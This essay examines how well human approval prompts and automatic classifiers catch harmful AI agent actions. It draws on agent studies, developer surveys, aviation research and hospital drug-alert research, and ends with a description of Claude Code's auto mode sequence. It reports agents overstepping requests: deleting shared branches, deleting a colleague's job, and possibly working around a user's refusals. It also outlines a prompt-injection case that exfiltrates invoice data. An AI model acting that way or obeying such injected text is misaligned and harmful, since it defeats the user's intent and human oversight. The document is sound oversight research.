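After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap between standing rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but did not reliably reduce total time.

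Most participants used their rules to put off the decision. Of the group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 went through in total.

The extra overreach came from the approvals. If this group had approved overreach at the first group's rate of 40.3%, only about 95 actions would have gone through, and the share blocked would have been about 61%, slightly above the first group's. It isn't clear why they approved so much more. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the groups differed in too many ways for Yan to test this.

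Setting the rule for private information to "never" would have blocked only overreach, because nothing in the user's request required access to it. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Their choice of "ask" was understandable, since they couldn't know in advance that they would lose nothing by refusing.

The study has several limits. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, to bring it closer in size to the others. Without the later recruits, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval is still 25.0 points, so the result doesn't depend on them, but the standing-rules group then has only 16 people. Participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study, with no real money or messages at stake. The four categories were broad, and people might have decided more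 in advance if they could have set a spending limit or named a recipient.

Overreach also isn't always harmful. Even in the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some people may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan asked participants beforehand how they wanted the assistant to handle such actions. The outcomes matched those preferences about as well under standing rules as under model review, so some of the approvals may have been deliberate.

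An "ask" rule only schedules an approval prompt, so it protects no better than that prompt. A "never" rule works best for actions the agent doesn't need to take to do its job. In the web shop, the reviewer can forbid the agent to email customers or delete the old database, and have a person do both after checking the result. Step 22 is harder because removing duplicates is part of the job, so the reviewer has to decide before the run what counts as a duplicate.

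## Asking for approval before each action

An "ask" rule only helps if the person who gets the prompt can tell a wrong action from a right one, usually in a few seconds and in the middle of other work.

### What the reviewer sees

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code manual, describes a Manual mode in which the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In Anthropic's example, the agent wants to run a project's tests, and the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts for that kind of command, say yes and hand later decisions to an automatic check, or say no.

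Users can easily misjudge what their answers to an approval prompt do. Choosing "Don't ask again" for a shell command also approves it in future sessions in the same project. But what `npm test` runs, for example, depends on a file that the agent may be able to edit, so the same command could later do something different. Users can add a comment to a yes or a no, but the agent receives a comment on a yes only after the action has run, so someone who answers "yes, but only the old files" has approved the whole command. A no normally stops the agent unless the user adds a comment, which gives it a reason and lets it continue another way.

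Browser agents ask for approval to use websites as well as to take single actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which the agent first proposes a plan listing the sites it will use. After the user approves the plan, the agent works on those sites and checks again before sensitive steps. Some sites need approval for every action, and the user can allow the action once, always allow actions on that site, or decline. Permanent permission for a site is broad, since on a webmail site it could cover sending messages as well as reading them. Even on sites the user always allows, the agent must ask before downloading files, entering sensitive information or granting authorisations. Anthropic also bars it from making purchases or permanently deleting anything.

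Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions. A user who wants to approve each command has to choose Manual mode or write rules that require approval.

### Judging a command in seconds

The reviewer first has to work out what the command does, which its text may not reveal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to the trouble in 31 of the reports. Prompts for file edits can be more informative because they show the changed lines. However, most prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

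The description beside the command is easier to read than the command itself, but the agent writes it, so an agent that has misunderstood something will describe its mistake as sensible. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company hides such descriptions from its automatic check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Human reviewers still see the descriptions.

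A reviewer who understands a command also has to decide whether it fits the task. In one example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

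Sometimes the evidence that an action is harmful comes from many steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who wants an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hostile note in one document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right. Similarly, at the web shop's step 39, the prompt would show a command to delete the old database, which the reviewer understands and has already approved in the plan. The command doesn't show that this database holds the only remaining copy of the records that step 22 deleted by mistake.

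The same researchers tested how much a better prompt would help. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of the prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
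| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance (95% interval, from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Stating it made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two versions. The web shop's lost records are that kind of case, so a general summary of what step 39 does might not be enough. A useful prompt would have to state, for example, that 412 customer records exist only in the old database.

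Better prompts also take longer. At the median times above, 50 prompts would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the combined effect. Few people would accept that for routine commands, but half a minute is a short delay before an irreversible one.

### One dangerous command per tester

Volunteers who know that their only job is to judge requests probably look more carefully than a programmer with work to finish. Anthropic reported a more realistic test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with an agent in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.

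Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran these commands through its automatic check.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

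| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did little to make up for the check's mistakes. They blocked six of the 116 commands that it let through, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it caught. Combining the check with the testers' decisions would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who clicks through prompts for commands that an automatic check has already allowed therefore adds very little, at least with prompts like these.

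Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap.

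The early figure matters more for anyone designing prompts, because even people who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts may stop the catch rate from falling to 5%, but on this evidence it wouldn't raise the rate much above 17%.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers, which is a serious limitation. Someone working on a live customer database has more reason to read a delete command. A tester might also have noticed the danger and reasonably approved the command anyway, because breaking a disposable environment hardly matters. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of developers said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

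Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in a post announcing that the product would become the default. It decided which commands were "clearly dangerous" and hasn't published the list. The comparison doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has measured false alarms on other data.

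Its figures from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These users had their own work at stake, but they also chose their mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

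Willison (2026), a software developer who follows agent security closely, readily accepted the finding about approval prompts and called confirmation fatigue "real", but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on hostile instructions hidden in documents and web pages.

The exact figure probably won't carry over to other settings. People guarding their own systems may well catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, but even if they caught three times as many, they would still approve 59% of them. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary approval prompts are a weak barrier against dangerous commands when those commands are mixed in with routine ones.

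### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may, but the approval rate also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If one command in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who rejects every wrong command and no others approves 99%, while someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. Users also reject commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach, which could easily hide this one-point difference.

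Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Users may have grown more careless, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Measuring how many wrong actions people catch requires planting some, as Anthropic did, or checking a sample of approved actions afterwards.

Users' efforts to avoid prompts are more informative. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a small study in which 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval. Some users knew the risk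 but turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session.

### What developers weigh, and when they stop

Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they decide what access to give an agent. Their answers were sensible and close to the criteria that should determine where approval prompts go, which are how far an action reaches and whether it can be reversed. Of the 107 survey participants who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear bounds. Many were less willing to allow deletion (69.2%) or to grant requests that didn't match the task (67.3%). More than half would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine.

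About three quarters of developers also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But they have to read a request to notice that it's unexpected, and just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Repetition and time pressure may explain this. In interviews, one developer said they worried about permissions at first, then saw many similar requests and "stopped caring", and another said they approved without much thought when rushing to deliver.

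Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because some systems learn from past answers which requests to stop asking about. Suppose the web shop's agent deletes several temporary tables before step 22 and the reviewer approves each time. A system that learns from these approvals could conclude that the reviewer is happy with deletions and let step 22 through without a prompt. But the reviewer may have approved out of boredom or because the temporary tables were worthless, and neither reason would justify deleting customer records at step 22.

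A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and took another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose separate answers for "don't do this" and "don't try to achieve this at all". Claude Code users can give the second answer in a comment, but the agent may not follow it. A rule in the harness is safer if someone can write one that is narrow enough.

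The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, and the survey had them report their own behavior by choosing from fixed answers. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read each request is probably below 47.7%. Even someone who reads carefully can miss the mistake, as the python3 setup.py example shows.

### Older evidence from phones and browsers

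People ignored security prompts long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises the main findings. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users attended to or understood the permissions listed when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept a consent dialog more or less automatically when it looks like familiar boilerplate. The underlying process is habituation, the weakening of a response as a stimulus repeats. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found it with repeated security warnings. Hospital doctors have the same problem with drug alerts.

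Habituation varies between warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied browser warnings in everyday use and found that their effectiveness depended strongly on design. This is encouraging, but approval prompts for agents are harder to design well. An Android permission concerns a resource such as the camera or the contact list, and its meaning stays much the same across apps. An agent may compose a new command each time, so the user has to judge afresh what it does and whether it fits the task, even though every prompt looks the same.

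### Pilots who consented without noticing

Boredom can't explain every missed mistake. In Olson and Sarter's study, the pilots who missed conflicts were trained professionals doing a familiar task, and each flew only eight descents. They did worst under time pressure.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over implementation. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, as when air traffic control tells a pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

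Olson gives an example from the flight management computer, which stores the route and altitude limits. In some aircraft, changing the landing runway also deletes the stored altitude limits, because the designers assumed that a new runway needs a new descent. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow those limits. Pilots often didn't notice the deletion, because they mostly check for the effects they expect.

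A reviewer who recognises the requested action may approve it without noticing its other effects. For example, an agent asked to tidy up might also delete shared branches. This is more likely when the approval prompt names only the main action. A better prompt would list everything the action will change, starting with anything outside the original request.

Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. Making reviewers suspicious of the agent may therefore not be enough to make them catch its errors.

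### The case for keeping prompts

The main argument for keeping prompts is that they are the last barrier before an irreversible action. Once step 34 has emailed every customer, a later review can't unsend the emails. A prompt also holds the action until someone answers. When Claude Code runs without a person present, its Manual mode denies any call that still needs approval rather than waiting.

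Once somebody answers the prompt, its protection depends on their judgment. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a wrong email to every customer would usually go out. Anthropic measured that rate on routine prompts, and a single prompt before step 34 might do better because it would stand out and could contain the full text and the number of recipients. The experiment with four kinds of prompt supports this, since people given the fullest information blocked about 76% of unsafe requests, while people shown only a description blocked 45%. But half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, and people tend to miss more when mistakes are rare. Nobody has shown that one well-designed prompt in a long, mostly correct run would do as well.

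Anthropic seems to accept the argument in part. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, in the same post that reports how few dangerous commands people caught. The advice is consistent with that finding if it leads to deliberate checks by someone who has set time aside for them, which the experiment didn't measure, but not if it just leads users to turn the old prompts back on. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

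Prompts also record who agreed to what, which can help an organisation reconstruct an accident. But a log of Anthropic's experiment would contain 910 approvals of dangerous commands and no indication of whether the tester had read the command, misunderstood it or decided it didn't matter.

It may also be unfair to hold people responsible for the actions they approve. Olson describes a "double bind" in which pilots are responsible for a flight but lack the authority to override the automation. Someone answering an approval prompt has the authority to refuse, but may not know enough to tell when they should. Holding them responsible won't help them see what's inside a script, and it may reduce the pressure on the prompt's designer to improve it.

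A more useful record would include exactly what the screen showed, the command that then ran, and how long the reviewer took. The first two need to match, but the system can execute something different from what the user approved. The time is a rough check on attention. Participants with the shortest prompt took a median of 16 seconds, so an approval after one second probably means the reviewer didn't read the prompt.

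## What hospital drug alerts show about asking too often

Hospitals have interrupted doctors with safety warnings for more than 20 years, and researchers have measured how doctors respond. When a doctor orders a drug, software called clinical decision support compares the order with the patient's record. It can warn of an allergy, a wrong dose, or a harmful interaction with another drug the patient takes.

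The warnings differ in how easily a doctor can get past them. A passive alert appears on the screen and needs no response. An interruptive alert holds up the doctor's work until they respond, but they can usually override it with a click or a short reason. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor takes a further step, such as phoning the pharmacy. An agent's approval prompt is closest to an interruptive alert.

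Alerts seem to improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported an improvement. Randomised trials, the stronger design, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies that tracked prescribing before and after a change (50 of 56). Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. One was a Dutch randomised trial in which interaction alerts reduced high-risk drug combinations and patients left intensive care sooner.

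### Doctors override most alerts

In a 2006 review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts, with a few exceptions such as serious overdose warnings, of which they overrode 27%. Newer figures are similar. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

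An override can be the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the allergy on file may be an error. Van der Sijs covers a study by Weingart and colleagues (2003) in which expert reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. But in another study van der Sijs covers, by Oppenheim and colleagues (2002), doctors overrode 48% of the correct alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems. O'Sullivan and colleagues found rates of inappropriate overriding from 3.2% to more than 90%, a range too wide for an average to mean much.

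Overrides rarely lead to visible harm. In the three studies that tracked patients, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Two of these studies also assessed whether the harm was preventable. Preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. A doctor who clicks past an alert without reading it will therefore almost never find out that it mattered.

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that need no action. But the override rate is a poor measure of it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue, and that review counted alerts. They describe a study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides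 but not the highest overall override rate. Doctors there may have misjudged one kind of alert while paying reasonable attention to the rest. In that case, showing fewer alerts wouldn't fix the problem, but explaining the danger more clearly might.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Applying this measure to agents would mean periodically repeating a planted-command test like Anthropic's.

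### One correct alert in 23

When dangerous orders are rare, most alerts are false, even if the software is fairly accurate. Suppose 1 order in 200 is dangerous. The software flags 90% of dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and raises no alert on 90% of safe ones (its specificity).

Out of 20,000 orders, 100 are dangerous and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 19,900 safe orders, or 1,990. The doctors see 2,080 alerts, of which 90 are correct, or about 1 in 23. With q as the chance that an order is dangerous, s as the sensitivity and k as the specificity:

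Share of alerts that are correct = qs / [qs + (1 − q)(1 − k)] = 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0995) = 4.3%

A doctor who responded correctly to every alert would override 95.7% of them, which happens to equal the highest rate in O'Sullivan's review. So a very high override rate can look like negligence even when every decision was correct.

| Dangerous orders | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 20,000 orders | Correct alerts |
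|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 90% | 2,080 | 1 in 23 |
| 1 in 200 | 100% | 90% | 2,090 | 1 in 21 |
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 99% | 289 | 1 in 3.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 90% | 2,800 | 1 in 3.1 |

Catching every dangerous order barely raises the share of alerts that are correct, because false alarms far outnumber correct alerts. Cutting false alarms by 90% makes nearly a third of alerts correct. Checking only a group of orders in which dangerous ones are ten times as common has about the same effect.

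The assumed 90% sensitivity is generous. Van der Sijs cites a test of pharmacy software on 16 important drug interactions, in which sensitivity ranged from 44% to 88% and specificity from 71% to 100%. In practice, too, few alerts seem to be useful. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) reports that only 1 alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant, or the patient's doctor was already dealing with the problem.

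Doctors must also recognise the correct alerts among the false ones. If they overrode 48% of the correct alerts, as in Oppenheim's study, they would stop only 47 of the 100 dangerous orders, although the software had flagged 90.

### Repeated alerts and busy doctors

Doctors might ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because they have grown used to the alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

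With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each additional five percentage points in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year, and about a quarter of reminders were repeats.

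The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, which is evidence against general busyness as the cause. But annual totals can't show whether a clinician was rushed on a particular afternoon, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

Ancker and colleagues also found no sign that clinicians gradually tuned out a new reminder. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one had acceptance that peaked early and then declined. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and other research has found a decline. In a trial that Ancker and colleagues cite (Embi and Leonard, 2012), doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

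The link with repetition is also open to doubt. The researchers couldn't judge more than a million alerts one by one, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. Clinicians with many repeats may also have had patients for whom the advice didn't fit. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which conflicts with the overload explanation.

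Still, repeating an alert achieved very little. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. For reminders, the figure was 87.9%. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts in the first place, so the 99.9% figure could hardly have been much lower.

### What happens after removing alerts

The obvious remedy is to switch off irrelevant alerts. Simpao and colleagues (2014), whose study Ancker and colleagues cite, report that when a children's hospital did this, the share of alerts its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%.

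That drop in the override rate doesn't show that the pharmacists became more attentive. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts and accept 7. If the hospital removes 50 alerts that they always override, 43 overrides and 7 acceptances remain, so the override rate falls to 86% even if they treat every remaining alert exactly as before. Removing the 50 alerts still saves time, which is reason enough to do it, but a lower override rate is weak evidence that people now catch more mistakes.

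Acceptance can also rise when a hospital adds alerts. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Pharmacists there revised the dose rule for a children's nasal spray in April 2024. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of this spray, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, 85% of the spray prescriptions flagged for dose were not issued. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December.

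A doctor can correct a flagged dose at once. The software also flagged 40,674 prescriptions because the drug didn't seem to match the diagnosis, but only 1.7% of those were stopped. Doctors may have disagreed with the rule, or known something about the patient that wasn't in the recorded diagnosis. Either way, the number of alerts alone doesn't explain how doctors respond to them.

### Sorting alerts by severity

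If most alerts are trivial, the serious ones should at least look different. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Over a year and 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at that hospital and 10% at the other.

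For the most severe interactions, compliance was 100% with sorting and 34% without. But the hospital that sorted its alerts used hard stops for these, so the 100% mostly shows that the block worked. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test of presentation, and compliance with those was 29% with sorting and 10% without. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, since this was a comparison of existing records and not a trial.

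A severity grade helps little if doctors can't see it or don't believe it. In Weingart's study, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts and 85% of low-level ones.

The Shanghai hospital's three levels differ in what the doctor has to do:

| Level | What the doctor must do | Flagged prescriptions | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
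| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

Each alert level covered different problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of making an alert harder to dismiss. Still, the reminders had very little effect. If an agent only announces a deletion in its log before carrying it out, that notice may be no more effective.

At the warning level, the system also sent the doctor's reason to a pharmacist for a second review if one was online, but it issued the prescription anyway if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. This is management by exception with a very short deadline, and about a fifth of the 1,384 reviews timed out. Pharmacists disapproved in 220 cases, and the doctor rejected their decision in 60 of those.

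### Blocking the order

Hard stops get the strongest response, but a trial at the University of Pennsylvania shows that they can go wrong even when the risk is serious. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues tried to stop doctors from combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that greatly increases warfarin's bleeding risk.

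The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already the usual practice. In the other group, the software refused the order. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, so the researchers called it a "nearly" hard stop.

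Success meant the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, which is another reason to think people can get used to an alert.

The university's ethics board ended the planned seven-month trial early because four patients hadn't received treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Their records showed no resulting infection or clot, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four was harmed. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block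 would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

An alert counted as a success if the doctor didn't reorder the drug, even when the patient urgently needed it. A team would make the same mistake if it judged an agent's prompts by how many actions reviewers refuse.

Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm, and the trial did not measure how much bleeding it prevented. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder. In fact 111 did, so the block changed the outcome about 85 times. Four treatments were delayed, so the block did more good than harm if the average benefit of a prevented order was more than about a twentieth (4/85) of the average harm of a delay. But the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so many of those 85 changes probably concerned the same people,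 which makes the true balance less favourable.

The earlier comparison of prompts and later review left out the harm of refusing a correct action. With a hard stop, it has to go in. Let f be the chance that the block stops a correct action and D the harm that results:

Block if qdH > c + (1 − q)fD

When q is small, nearly every action the block stops is correct, so even a modest fD can outweigh the benefit. A hard stop therefore needs a narrow trigger and a quick way for someone with good reason to override it.

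### Alerts that come at the wrong moment

Doctors also override alerts that are correct but badly timed. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, participants said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One participant, who had opened a chart with a specific goal, said that "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority". Most of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied also appeared at that moment.

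An alert can also appear before the doctor has enough information to act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing a prescription, though doctors may have chosen them because they were convenient to click. On another 182 occasions, the doctor asked for a reminder at the next visit.

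Some alerts appear when a doctor can't usefully respond because a colleague hasn't finished their part. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that tells doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It appears if the doctor opens that task before the pharmacist has finished with it.

At the web shop's step 22, likewise, the prompt should appear only after the agent has listed the matched customer records.

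### From prescriptions to agent prompts

The same base-rate arithmetic applies to agents, with worse results. A drug alert appears because the software has found a possible problem, but a prompt before every shell command appears whether or not anything is wrong. Such a prompt has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so the share of prompts that need a refusal equals q, the share of commands that are wrong. If 1 command in 200 is wrong, the reviewer needs to refuse 1 prompt in 200, whereas 1 in 23 of the doctor's alerts is correct.

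These override rates don't apply to agents, because the person and the software have swapped roles. A doctor who knows the patient chooses the drug and the software checks it, so even a doctor who overrides an alert without reading it has thought about the prescription. With an agent, the software chooses the action and a person checks it, so if the reviewer approves a command without reading it, perhaps nobody has thought about it.

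Doctors rely heavily on what they know about the patient. Isaac, Weissman and Davis (2009) found in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* that clinicians were far less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had taken the drug before (odds ratio 0.03). The same pattern appears in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), a study of alerts that warn when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 96% of these alerts for patients who had never used such painkillers and 40% for patients who had. Past use is evidence, though not proof, that a drug is safe for that patient. A reviewer who remembers approving ten similar commands has much weaker evidence that the eleventh is safe, since it may have a different target.

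Reviewers could also have an advantage when they didn't write the command, because they have no decision of their own to defend. The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test is little evidence of that advantage.

Removing repeated questions should help with agents too, provided the questions are the same. A hospital can suppress an alert about a particular pair of drugs for a particular patient. An agent can likewise stop asking about the same operation on the same target, such as overwriting one scratch file.

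Hospitals also have pharmacists and nurses who may catch a bad prescription after the doctor has overridden the alert, although van der Sijs notes that doctors who count on the pharmacy may take less care themselves. An agent's command, by contrast, usually takes effect as soon as the reviewer approves it.

Hard stops are probably easier to justify for agents than for doctors, because a delay usually does less harm. If a block at step 39 stops the web shop's agent from deleting the old database, the shop pays for some extra storage until someone responds. But a block halfway through the switch to the new database could leave the shop unable to take orders, so a reviewer would need to be on call for it.

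## Letting an automatic check decide which actions a person sees

A drug alert appears only when software has found a possible problem. Approval prompts can work the same way if a second model checks each action before it runs, allows most of them, and sends some of the rest to a person. Claude Code does this in auto mode, as does OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with its Auto-review feature.

### Auto mode, step by step

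Claude Code puts each action through a fixed sequence, which Anthropic sets out in its manual:

1. The user's standing rules apply first, except for very broad allow rules.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows reads and edits to files in the project folder, except edits to sensitive files such as the agent's own settings.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges everything else, which is mostly shell commands and network access.
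4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and manual prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

A single block therefore doesn't usually produce a prompt. Instead, the user gets a notification and can retry the action by hand from a list of recent denials. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions include a block at Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode.

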